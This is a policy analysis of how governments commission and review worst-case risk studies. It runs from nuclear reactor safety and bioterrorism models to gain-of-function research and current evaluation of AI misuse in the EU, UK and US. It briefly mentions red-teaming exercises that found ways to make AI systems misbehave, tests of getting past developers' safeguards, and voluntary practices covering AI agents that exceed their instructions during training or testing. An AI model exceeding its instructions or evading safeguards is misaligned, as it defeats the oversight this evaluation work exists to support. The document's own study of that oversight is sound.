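By then the commission had started a new study that would estimate probabilities as well as consequences. The commission's credibility was low, so it hired an outsider, Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT. Rasmussen worked part-time, and Saul Levine, a commission employee, managed the project, which involved nearly 60 experts and cost several million dollars.

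Some of the sponsor's leaders had a result in mind. The general manager expected the study to "bury WASH-740", according to notes kept by a staff member. One commissioner, James Ramey, opposed estimating casualties until Rasmussen had shown that accidents were improbable. He relented in May 1973, when Rasmussen offered a rough preliminary estimate that the worst case would cause 1,400 early deaths and had a one in 10 billion chance of happening each year. This estimate was a guess, since Rasmussen had done little of the planned analysis, but the commission liked it and approved the full study on that basis.

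The analysis used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken pipe, and shows everything that could happen next. A fault tree starts with a bad outcome, such as a pump that doesn't run, and works backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. The team assigned each small failure a probability, using operating data where possible and judgement elsewhere, and combined these to estimate the probability of a core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts.

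The August 1974 draft estimated the chance of a core meltdown at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, nearly 60 times the one in a million the commission had assumed. The final report rounded this to one in 20,000. Nuclear insurers' estimates later proved more accurate than that government figure. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several systems at once, which surprised most people, including Rasmussen. The sponsor's hopes evidently did not determine the main result.

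Ramey had asked for a comparison with everyday risks, and it became the core of the executive summary. The version of the summary on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website claims that non-nuclear events were "about 10,000 times more likely" than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. The comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident and left out later cancers. The summary disclosed this in a footnote but not in the graph labels.

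### The Lewis review

The final report came out in October 1975 and met fierce criticism. In July 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed seven people, under the physicist Harold Lewis, to examine it. Some had criticized the study, some had defended it, and others had taken no part in the debate. After a year of study and testimony, the group presented its findings in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). Lewis wrote in his covering letter that the commissioners had never tried to influence the group.

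The reviewers thought the method was sound and wanted the commission to use it more. They could not tell whether the core-melt probability was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were "greatly understated". There was too little operating experience to settle the question. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt, but there would be about a 5% chance of such a record even if the true probability were 1% per reactor-year, which is 170 times the study's estimate.

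One of the worst errors concerned the emergency shutdown system. Its parts might all fail for the same reason, as had nearly happened in Germany, where every new relay in one reactor's shutdown circuit had the same badly cured coating. The study team estimated the chance of such a shared failure by taking the geometric mean of an upper and a lower bound that were a million times apart. With bounds of one in 1,000 and one in a billion, for example, this gives one in a million, which is 1,000 times less than the upper bound. Lewis and colleagues called the practice "most deplorable", because the lower bound had no bearing on the question and only made the risk look smaller.

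Other errors may instead have led the study to overstate the risk. The reviewers suspected that it underestimated operators' ability to stop an accident once it had begun, because people improvise in ways that are hard to include in a diagram. For the same reason, it might have missed mistakes that make an accident worse. The reviewers saw no way to weigh these two errors against each other, so they criticised the width of the range but not its centre.

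Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* later compared the Lewis group's findings with those of EPRI, the power companies' research institute. It concluded that the Reactor Safety Study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too narrow. So analysts who thought reactors were safer than the study had estimated still agreed with Lewis that it had understated the uncertainty.

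### How the checking had failed

Lewis and colleagues explained at length why earlier reviewers had not corrected these faults. The report was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and readers who tried to follow a calculation went from one appendix to another without reaching the end of it. Reviewers had little time between the draft and the final version. Most of the people competent to check the work had jobs in the reactor industry and might have hesitated to criticise it.

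The study's staff also responded badly to valid criticism. One company found 45 deficiencies in the draft and, by its count, 34 of them remained in the final version. Several reviewers asked the staff to use the term "early fatalities" in the summary's graphs, but the staff did not do so. When others raised the danger to groundwater, the staff replied that contamination in a small river would stay well below the legal limit. The Lewis group repeated the calculation with the study's figures and found a level ten times above the limit.

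A member of the study team described two ways to treat quality control in reactor construction. One was to collect only evidence that the controls worked, but he recommended the other, honest approach. The final report left out the section on quality control, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, alleged deliberate dishonesty. The reviewers rejected the charge but strongly disapproved of the team even considering the first approach. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, dissociated himself from this part of the review.

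The study had also left out sabotage. Lewis and colleagues approved of this omission because, they wrote, nobody could estimate the probability of sabotage with any confidence. They cited analyses which concluded that the worst consequences of sabotage should not exceed those of the worst accident. A planner could therefore use the accident study to judge how severe an attack could be without estimating how likely one was.

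In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected its own study, WASH-1400. Nuclear Monitor (2007), a campaign newsletter, quotes a statement in which the regulator said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a minor fault and a series of human errors, the kind of accident that WASH-1400 had identified as the main risk. The study's reputation recovered, although one accident is weak evidence of whether its estimate of one in 17,000 was right. When the regulator drafted a successor study in 1989, it asked for a formal peer review of the methods and conclusions before relying on them.

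### Terrorists as chance events

Thirty years after WASH-1400, the US government tried to estimate the probability of deliberate attacks, something the Lewis group had thought impossible. A 2004 presidential directive called for regular assessments of biological threats. The Department of Homeland Security completed the first in 2006 and commissioned the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review it.

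The assessment compared the expected harm from 28 biological agents. Like the reactor study, it used an event tree, but the early branches were an attacker's decisions about which agent to use and where. Specialists supplied probabilities for these decisions, and the model treated those probabilities like the chance that a valve sticks.

A valve doesn't respond to an inspection of the valve next to it, but an attacker may respond to a change in defences. Suppose a group could attack target A, killing 1,000 people, or target B, killing 800, and specialists give an 80% chance that it chooses A. The expected toll of an attack is

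0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 800 = 960 deaths.

The government then protects A so well that an attack there would kill only 100. If the analyst does not change the probabilities, the expected toll falls by three quarters, to 240. But an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible will now choose B and kill 800, only a fifth fewer than the 1,000 they would have killed before, so an official using the first calculation would greatly overrate the protection.

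The 2008 report *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, from the National Research Council, the Academies' research arm, had as one of its main criticisms the way the department's assessment treated terrorist behaviour. The report also found needlessly complicated probability models, far more detail than the data could support, and mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results. It included alternatives from outside experts, among them models in which the attacker chooses the best available option.

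Such models assume that the attacker always finds the most harmful option, but real attackers lack information, stick to familiar methods and make poor choices. The assumption is therefore reasonable for an upper bound on severity but doubtful for expected harm. An event tree can also account for an attacker who adapts, if specialists re-estimate the attacker's choices after each change in defences. This requires more work for every measure the government wants to compare, and the specialists have to predict reactions that nobody has observed.

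Staged models of AI misuse have the same problem if they keep the rate of attempts on each route fixed after a developer blocks one.

### The department's reply

When the Academies' committee first met in August 2006, it heard briefings from the department and its contractors but did not have the assessment it was reviewing. The National Academies acknowledged that the committee based its first recommendations solely on those briefings. The department was also paying for the review, under a contract named in the National Research Council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements*.

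In its reply to the final report, the Department of Homeland Security complained that the committee had gone far beyond its task of reviewing the method. It also objected that many of the key recommendations merely repeated or slightly expanded those in the interim report. But a committee that still sees the same fault two years later has good reason to mention it again, unless the department has explained why it isn't a fault.

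The department's argument about method was more substantial. Its supporting documents include a poll of specialists in risk and decision analysis, a survey of published work that used probabilities for an "intelligent adversary", and a long response to the alleged mathematical errors. The dispute was therefore partly between two schools of risk analysts, and the committee could not settle it by citing a consensus.

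The department publicly promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in the updates it planned to make every two years, but it kept the power to decide which ones qualified. In 2010 a second Academies committee reviewed the department's risk analysis as a whole and found that only the work on natural disasters was yet good enough to support decisions. This finding gives little reason to think the department had thoroughly fixed this programme, although the committee was judging many others too.

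### Once in 10,000 years or once in 33 billion

Another dispute began over gain-of-function research, in which scientists change a pathogen in ways that may make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. They do this partly to learn which natural strains are dangerous. Critics feared that a modified strain could escape and start a pandemic.

In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the public health specialist Thomas Inglesby published an estimate of that risk for influenza. Using the record of American high-security laboratories, they put the chance that a worker is infected by accident at 0.2% per laboratory per year. They multiplied this by a 5% to 60% chance that the infection spreads widely, and got roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year a laboratory does such work. Even at the low end, one pandemic per 10,000 laboratory-years, the expected death toll is large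 because a pandemic could kill millions.

Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist whose experiments were central to the dispute, replied in 2015 that an infection that spread to others would occur less than once in 33 billion years. That rate is over three million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's low estimate.

The gap came mostly from the first factor. Lipsitch and Inglesby used an average from many laboratories that handled various pathogens. Fouchier thought this average was irrelevant to his laboratory, and he reduced the probability to account for its extra barriers, its few, highly trained workers, vaccination, and plans for quarantine and treatment.

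Each reduction may be reasonable alone, but the result depends on whether the safeguards can fail together. Suppose a laboratory starts from the 0.2% rate and adds five safeguards, each of which stops nine cases in ten. If they are independent, they cut the risk by a factor of 100,000, to once in 50 million years. Now suppose that in one case in 100 a worker is infected without noticing, which defeats all five safeguards because nobody isolates or treats a person who seems healthy. The risk then can't fall below 0.002% a year, or once in 50,000 years. The Lewis group had found the same weakness in the reactor study's treatment of shared failures.

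Fouchier was right that a good laboratory should be safer than average, but no laboratory could collect enough experience to support a figure of 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's infection rate at least came from recorded infections.

### Gryphon's answer: compare the strains

In October 2014, the US government had stopped funding such research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, according to meeting minutes from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB, 2016), a panel that advises the government. The NSABB wrote a framework for a study of the risks and benefits, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to carry out the study. According to a draft report by an NSABB working group, the NIH used the framework to guide its supervision of Gryphon and ordered a separate analysis of the ethics.

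Gryphon took eight months. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, describes the aim as finding the change in risk when a laboratory works on a modified strain instead of a natural one. This avoided the quarrel over escape rates. The risk from accidents is

chance of an escape × chance that it spreads × deaths if it does.

If two strains are in the same laboratory under the same rules, the first factor is about the same for both, so it cancels out when their risks are compared. If one strain is three times as likely to spread as the other and twice as deadly, it carries six times the risk, whether escapes happen once in 10,000 years or once in 33 billion.

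The comparison shows which experiments deserve most attention, but not whether any of them is safe enough. That depends on the size of the baseline risk, because six times a negligible risk is still negligible. Lipsitch and Fouchier could both have accepted the ratio and still reached opposite conclusions about safety.

The ratio also depends on the natural strain chosen for comparison. If that strain were ten times as dangerous, the modified one would appear to carry 0.6 times the risk instead of six times. Casagrande took up this point a month later in a talk on the study's gaps, which discussed the possibility of using the 1918 pandemic virus for comparison, although almost any strain would look mild beside it.

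*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, Meyer and Berger, 2015) describes Gryphon's analysis of accidents as quantitative and its analysis of deliberate misuse as only "semi-quantitative". The misuse analysis covered theft, attacks on laboratories, and the use of published results to cause harm. For published results, Gryphon compared what new studies might reveal with what was already in print, and judged that the influenza literature already contained much of the information that caused concern.

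That was a judgement about the baseline, with no estimate of how many people might act on the information or how much harm they could do. The baseline also changes with every new paper and each release of an AI model.

### Who checked Gryphon's work

The NSABB discussed the results at a public meeting in January 2016. Its *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of GOF Studies* (2016) shows that the board asked whether the assumptions were sound and whether the study had overstated or understated any risks. These were good questions, but the board had also designed the study, so it was partly judging its own choices. An entirely separate reviewer might have challenged the comparison with natural strains more strongly.

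Outsiders had little time to review Gryphon Scientific's report. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015), a scientist at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, complained of having less than a month to comment on a thousand pages. The reactor study's reviewers had made almost the same complaint 40 years earlier. Klotz covered only the chapter on accidents and relied largely on Gryphon's own numbers.

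In May 2016 the NSABB concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function studies carried risks serious enough to need extra oversight. The health department adopted a special review process for such studies in December 2017, and the funding pause ended. Gryphon's work had helped officials sort the experiments, but the size of the risk from the worst of them remained as disputed as before.

### When the estimate itself seemed dangerous

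The final case began as a university study that no agency had commissioned. Lawrence Wein, a professor of management science at Stanford, and his student Yifan Liu modelled a deliberate poisoning of the American milk supply. They estimated that an attack could harm hundreds of thousands of people and compared measures that might prevent it.

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish their paper on 25 May 2005, but the Department of Health and Human Services asked it not to. In a letter quoted by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, Assistant Secretary Stewart Simonson called the paper a "roadmap for terrorists". The journal waited while its publisher, the National Academy of Sciences, talked to officials. It published the paper four weeks late, according to The Scientist's *PNAS publishes bioterror paper after all*. BioEd Online's *Bioterror paper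 gets online* reports that there were no substantive changes.

Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, gave its reasons in a 2005 editorial, *Modeling attacks on the food supply*. He argued that anyone could already find the sensitive facts on the internet and that the analysis would help people prevent an attack. Officials were not persuaded, and HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism* quotes a spokesman who replied that the department, not the Academy, would have to deal with any consequences.

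Alberts's first argument is the uniqueness test that RAND had applied to maps a year earlier, and it meets the same objection. A model adds to the facts it uses by showing which ones matter most. In this case, the result that showed the industry where to spend money on protection could also have shown an attacker where protection was weakest. His second argument is stronger. Thousands of people in farming, transport and food processing could act on the findings, and a secret report would have reached few of them.

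Nobody estimated the benefit or the danger that the two sides were weighing. The public record shows no such attack since publication, but there had been none before it either, so the absence of attacks is little evidence that the Academy was right to publish.

The department that wanted the paper withheld also had an interest in the outcome, because Wein and Liu criticised the government's reliance on voluntary safety guidelines from the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of that department. Simonson's fears may have been entirely sincere, but if the department had decided alone, an outsider could not have known whether its objection was sincere or self-interested.

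### Modeller, sponsor, reviewer and publisher

Separating the modeller from the sponsor seems to protect the numbers better than it protects their presentation. Rasmussen's team found a much higher chance of a core melt than the Atomic Energy Commission had hoped for, and published it. The commission's influence shows mainly in the executive summary, the part most policymakers read. As a remedy, the Lewis group suggested that an agency that wants to compare the risk with other dangers, or to argue that it is acceptable, should do so in a separate document.

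The sponsor's money is harder to remove, and may matter less than the reviewers' working conditions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed the Lewis group to examine the commission's own study. The group criticized the study severely, and the commission acted on the criticism within months. The group had a year, cooperation from the staff, members from both sides of the debate and the freedom to work as it chose. The Academies' committee was also independent, but it started without the document it was reviewing, and its work ended in an argument about whether it had exceeded its task. A sponsor that wants a useful review should agree on the task in advance, hand over the full model and commit to answering each criticism in writing.

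Banning reviewers with any stake in the subject would probably make reviews worse, because most people who understand reactors or viruses well enough work with them. The Lewis group instead included both known opponents and known supporters. Advice on a study's design is useful early, while the modeller can still act on it, but a different panel should judge the result.

The decision to publish should also be independent of any agency with a stake in the results. The Atomic Energy Commission withheld the 1965 update for eight years because the figures were embarrassing, whereas the Academy heard the government's objections to Wein and Liu's paper and then made its own decision. Some estimates are too dangerous to publish in full, but reviewers with security clearance can still check the whole model, and the government can publish the range of results, the main assumptions and the reviewers'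 verdict.

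## How governments commission and check the modelling for AI

Governments now fund a lot of work on AI misuse, but most of it tests what models can do without estimating how many people an attack could kill or how much it could cost. The clearest attempt to connect model capabilities to estimates of harm is a group of contracts that the European Commission put out to tender in 2025.

### What the European Commission is buying

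The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, with stricter duties for the most capable models. The European Commission's AI Office monitors whether the companies comply, and can run its own evaluation of a model. The Commission can then ask a company to reduce a risk or restrict access to the model.

The European Commission's tender for outside help, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (2025), has six lots. Five each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks. The sixth covers software for testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

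MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) puts the contract's total value at €9 million, and a listing on licitatia.ro, a Romanian tender site, gives €9.33 million. If the lots were equal in value and each ran for three years, as the CBRN lot does, each would receive about €500,000 a year. That would pay for a small team, but probably not for repeated laboratory trials with hundreds of volunteers.

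For each of the five risks, the contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. It also develops tests that are private to the Commission, fits existing public tests into the same framework, and writes a standard procedure for assessing a model. The Commission can order uplift studies and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The exact tasks vary by lot.

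It makes sense to start with a risk model, because the contractor can then build tests for the steps that matter most.

The workshops also have to set thresholds, which is harder to justify. Specialists can estimate that an attack has a 0.5% chance each year, but whether that is too high is a political question. The Lewis group advised keeping such judgements separate from the estimate for reactors, and the same advice applies here. The AI Office takes part in the workshops, so accountable officials can at least make that judgement themselves. It would be safer if they set the thresholds after the risk model was finished and another team had checked it.

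The CBRN lot went to a consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, and its subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for weapons expertise, and Equistamp for building tests. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. The consultancy Technopolis Group announces in *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* that it will work on sociotechnical risk.

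The consortium announced its selection in February 2026, and the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models that August. The AI Office may therefore have to judge some companies' risk assessments before its own risk model is ready. FAR.AI's announcement describes work for the AI Office and doesn't mention a public report.

### The British and American institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025 to emphasise crime and national security. Its researchers test whether frontier models could help with chemical, biological or computer attacks, and whether people can get past the developers' safeguards. Developers often voluntarily give AISI access to their models before release.

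The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, also relies on voluntary agreements. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its main task is to agree on tests with developers and evaluate AI abilities that could threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

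CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The center has stopped publishing its safety reports on particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

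In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think the move could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since a better-funded center could run more tests without publishing any of the results.

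On 3 August, the White House announced a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. But Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House didn't release the document, the measures it would use or a start date. The document was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

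On 16 October, CAISSI and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that one of them is to have independent outsiders assess a developer's controls. However, the practices cover AI agents that exceed their instructions during training or testing, not people who misuse a model.

The center also works with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. Their average score was around 50%, and the best scored about 67%. Models often answered even when they recognised a question could have a harmful use.

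### What the National Academies were asked

The National Academies have published two studies on AI and misuse since 2025. Neither gives a figure for deaths or dollar losses, and the remit of each study made such a figure unlikely.

The Department of Defense requested the first study under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and helped pay for it. The result was the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). A committee of 12 reviewed the literature and held three public meetings between August and October 2024. It concentrated on AI tools trained on biological data and excluded general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It used no classified information, and the National Academies say the report is not a threat assessment.

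The National Academies committee assessed the extra capability that AI tools provide, which is close to uplift, and how much harm could result. Available tools could already help design toxins, but the committee judged that the harm would probably be local. Changing an existing pathogen was harder, because the tools could model only some of the relevant features and lacked enough data. No available tool could design a virus from scratch. The committee thought that this ability, if developed, would be the most significant way AI could raise the risk of an epidemic or pandemic, though someone would still have to make the virus.

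These conclusions describe severity only as local, epidemic or pandemic, which is enough to rank the three dangers but not enough for an official to decide how much to spend on a safeguard.

The committee knew its findings could soon be out of date, so it proposed an "if-then" strategy. Agencies would name in advance the datasets and abilities that should prompt a new assessment. For example, if an AI model could reliably generate a new virus capable of reproducing, they would assess the risk of a weapon. In September 2025, six months after the report, a team announced working viruses with genomes written by an AI model. The team included Brian Hie, who had written a background paper for the committee. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, and the team started from a known virus, so the result doesn't directly refute the committee's findings. But the ability was closer than a reader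 of the report might have assumed.

The committee addressed the proposal to the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute. An if-then strategy needs an organisation that will still be monitoring when its conditions are met. By then President Trump had revoked the executive order that led to the study, and the institute has since changed its name and lost its permanent director.

Three specialists wrote the second study, *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026), which came out in June 2026. The Academies started it themselves with money from a private family fund. It is a rapid expert consultation, which is shorter than a full committee report, and its terms ruled out formal findings, conclusions or recommendations.

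The three specialists drew on the technical literature and on outside experts from companies, universities and government. They expect AI to favour attackers in the near term, because attackers can use it to shorten much of their work, while defenders still have to coordinate many people and avoid breaking the systems they repair. In the longer term, AI could favour defenders, who can see more of their own networks than an attacker can.

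The consultation does not estimate losses. According to the National Academies, there is no widely accepted framework for measuring what AI can do in cyberattacks or how that changes over time, which helps to explain the omission. SaferAI's figures are uncertain, but critics can dispute them more easily than the phrase "a period of elevated risk", which is consistent with almost any loss.

Neither study covers the case that worries many specialists most, in which a person uses a general-purpose model for help with a biological attack. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026), the Academies' summary of their AI work, highlights these two studies and one on the future of work, but none on that case.

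### Who checks a developer's own estimate

Most estimates of the risk from a particular model come from the company that made it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, and OpenAI decides when to ask outsiders to test a model or give an opinion.

Before releasing gpt-oss, for instance, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its worst-case tests. The model card says the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered urgent. These figures are more informative than a statement that experts had reviewed the work. But OpenAI chose the reviewers and decided which recommendations to follow, so the review was closer to advice than an independent check.

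The EU has gone further with its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, though Meta declined to. Signatories must model each major risk, estimate its probability and severity, and give the AI Office a report when they release a model. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for qualified ones and found none.

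Qualified evaluators are scarce, so the second exception may matter. The code also lets companies express risk as a probability distribution, a score or a position on a matrix. If one company reported a 0.2% yearly chance of 100,000 deaths and another a "moderate" risk, the AI Office could not compare them without a model of its own, which the tender could supply.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, summarise the results for each new frontier model, and say how far they involved outside evaluators. They may remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security, but they must say what kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years. Legislators dropped a requirement for yearly outside audits that was in an earlier draft of the act. Illinois is due to introduce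 audits from 2028.

The value of an audit depends on what the auditor checks. If a developer promises to run three tests, estimate the risk and have a senior committee review the result, an auditor can confirm that all of this happened even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of 100. Someone else has to check whether the risk model leaves out an attack path, or whether a figure such as Righetti's rate of attempts is reasonable.

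In 2011 American banking regulators told banks to have their financial models validated by people who had not built them. They described three parts of the work: examining whether the theory and data are sound, checking over time that the model still works as intended, and comparing its predictions with what happened. A validator could do the first two for a model of AI misuse, but could compare predictions with outcomes only for frequent harms such as common cybercrime.

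### What Congress has proposed

No federal law fills the gap. In November 2026 the Associated Press described the American industry as "largely entrusted to police itself". Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would make developers take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy before releasing their most advanced systems. The department, which has long experience of secret work on weapons, would then have guaranteed access to those systems. It would also run the tests, judge the results and keep the secrets.

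A 2023 bill by Representatives Ted Lieu, Ken Buck and Anna Eshoo would have created an AI commission with 20 members from both parties, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Such a commission could ask how severe misuse might become, so the government wouldn't rely on a single agency to raise the question. It would still need someone to do the modelling and a legal right to see the evidence.

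President Trump has asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks, according to the White House. The president appoints the council, so an outside review of its report would be useful. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) argued in October that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes results on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence. That argument could also apply to government reports about AI.

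### Money, questions, access and publication

Whether a study is independent depends on who pays for it, who sets the question, who can examine the AI model and who decides what to publish. The organisations that do this work are rarely independent in all four ways.

Governments pay for nearly all of the work described here. This is less of a problem than it may seem, because governments don't usually profit from selling AI models, though they may want their own country's companies to succeed. The bigger concern is that a small non-profit that depends on the next contract may hesitate to tell an official that the last one was badly designed. Funding from a developer creates a more direct conflict of interest, and ownership by a developer can too. Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, and Scale now builds tests with the American institute. This doesn't show that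 DualChem favours Meta's models, but the government should have someone else check whether it does.

The choice of question can change a study's conclusions even when the data stay the same. The biology committee answered its question carefully, but chatbots were out of scope, so readers can learn little from its findings about the tools a novice would probably use. A newspaper could still report that the Academies had found AI unable to design a new virus, and many readers would take this to cover all AI. The Academies chose a broader question for the cybersecurity consultation, but it could not make recommendations. A sponsor could reduce this problem by letting outside reviewers comment on the question before the work begins.

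Access to models is the hardest thing to get without a law. The British and American institutes need developers' cooperation, and a developer that disliked a published result could offer less access next time, which an institute would find hard to prove. The AI Office is in a stronger position because the AI Act allows it to request access to a model and fine a company that refuses. The GAO avoided the problem by testing products that anyone could use, but it could examine the models only with their safeguards in place. The Academies' committees didn't test models.

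American practice has been weakest on publication. In October 2024, NIST supported an exercise near Washington in which AI researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems. *Wired* reported in August 2025 that they found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by spreading misinformation or leaking personal data. NIST had a report ready before the Biden administration left office but never published it. People involved told the magazine that it was one of several AI documents held back for fear of a clash with the incoming administration.

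The exercise was not a worst-case study, and an analyst could have learned little about deaths from its results. It is still a useful warning, because it was reportedly withheld for political reasons and not to avoid helping attackers. An outsider who sees only that a report is missing can't tell which reason applies. The same is true of CAISSI's missing evaluations, some of which might contain details that should stay secret.

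There is also good reason to keep some tests private. Developers train their models on huge amounts of text, and a model may learn the answers to public questions without gaining the ability the test is meant to measure. Scale withheld DualChem's data for this reason, and the Commission wants private tests too. But secrecy prevents outsiders from finding bad questions. A government can publish how the specialists wrote the questions, how human experts scored and how often they disagreed with the answer key, while a second team checks the questions themselves.

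### The same few organisations

The field is so small that the same organisations are involved at every stage. SecureBio, which wrote the virology test, also reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss and helped analyse the laboratory trial with novices. It had already won a biological testing contract from the American institute when it joined the European consortium, according to SecureBio (2026), and it will bring its virology test into the Commission's framework.

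SaferAI built the nine cyber risk models and is now helping to model CBRN risk for the Commission. In October 2025 the British government paid it £63,542.92 to review AISI's risk assessment methods, according to DSIT's contract notice, *Justification* (2025). DSIT awarded the contract directly, on the grounds that competition was absent for technical reasons. GovAI published Righetti's estimate of the risk from a lone attacker and will do threat modelling for the European consortium.

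Because of this overlap, a government can hear the same assumption from several sources and mistake it for independent agreement when it began in one organisation. The overlap isn't evidence of wrongdoing, and excluding everyone with a stake would make the advice worse, as it would have with reactors. The British contract is a good sign, since it shows an institute paying an outsider to criticise its methods.

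Suppose that a team reviewing a risk model has a 20% chance of missing any given error. If two teams work independently, both miss it 4% of the time. Now suppose that half of the errors are in a test that both teams rely on, and that whenever one team misses such an error, so does the other. The chance that both miss an error is then

0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 12%,

three times as high as with independent teams. Hiring a third team that relied on the same test would bring this down only to about 10%. Paying for a second virology test by different specialists would probably help more.

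Governments should also ask advisers to declare intellectual as well as financial interests. Scientists at SecureBio, for example, have argued publicly that hands-on skill is a weak barrier to biological misuse, and an assumption about that barrier is central to any CBRN risk model. They may well be right, but the Commission should still make sure the workshops include someone who holds the opposite view, and record how the estimate changes under each view.

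### Four ways to organise the work

A government that wants a worst-case estimate can hire one contractor, pay several teams to work in parallel, use a standing institute or ask an academy to convene a panel. These options differ most in how they handle disagreement and secret information.

| Design | Dissent | Secret material |
|---|---|---|
| One contractor | Partners usually settle it before they deliver | The contract can limit access, but few people can then check the work |
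| Parallel teams | The gap between the results makes it visible | More people need access, so leaks are more likely |
| Standing institute | Staff can argue internally, but usually publish one position | Staff can have security clearance and lasting access |
| Academy panel | Members seek consensus, and someone who disagrees can add a statement | Most work is public, though a panel can produce a classified annex |

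A single contractor is cheap and quick to direct, and the European lots follow this design. Each of the five risk lots covers a different risk, so they are not parallel teams. If FAR.AI's partners disagreed about how many people are willing to attempt an attack, the AI Office might see only their compromise. It could avoid this at almost no cost by asking for each partner's estimate.

Commissioning parallel teams is the best way to find out how much an estimate depends on who made it. Assuming the tender's lots are equal in value, a second CBRN team would cost the Commission about €1.6 million, adding a sixth to the price of the whole tender. The expense would be justified for a risk that could involve millions of deaths. The sponsor has to choose both teams for their competence, because teams picked for their opposing opinions would produce very different estimates whatever the evidence.

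Unlike a temporary group, a standing institute can test each new model as it appears, and its staff remember why they changed a method. AISI can also keep dangerous details on its own systems. But an institute belongs to a department, and a government can quickly change its leaders, reporting line and publishing practices, as happened with the American institute. An institute with a fixed term for its director and a legal duty to publish would be harder to silence.

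An academy panel is usually the most credible option but the slowest. Because it seeks consensus, it can also leave out important disagreements. If ten of 12 members think a dangerous ability is decades away and two expect it within three years, all 12 can still sign a statement that no current tool has it. But a planner most needs to know that they disagree about how soon one will. The biology committee's main findings were about current tools, though nothing in its report shows that its members were divided.

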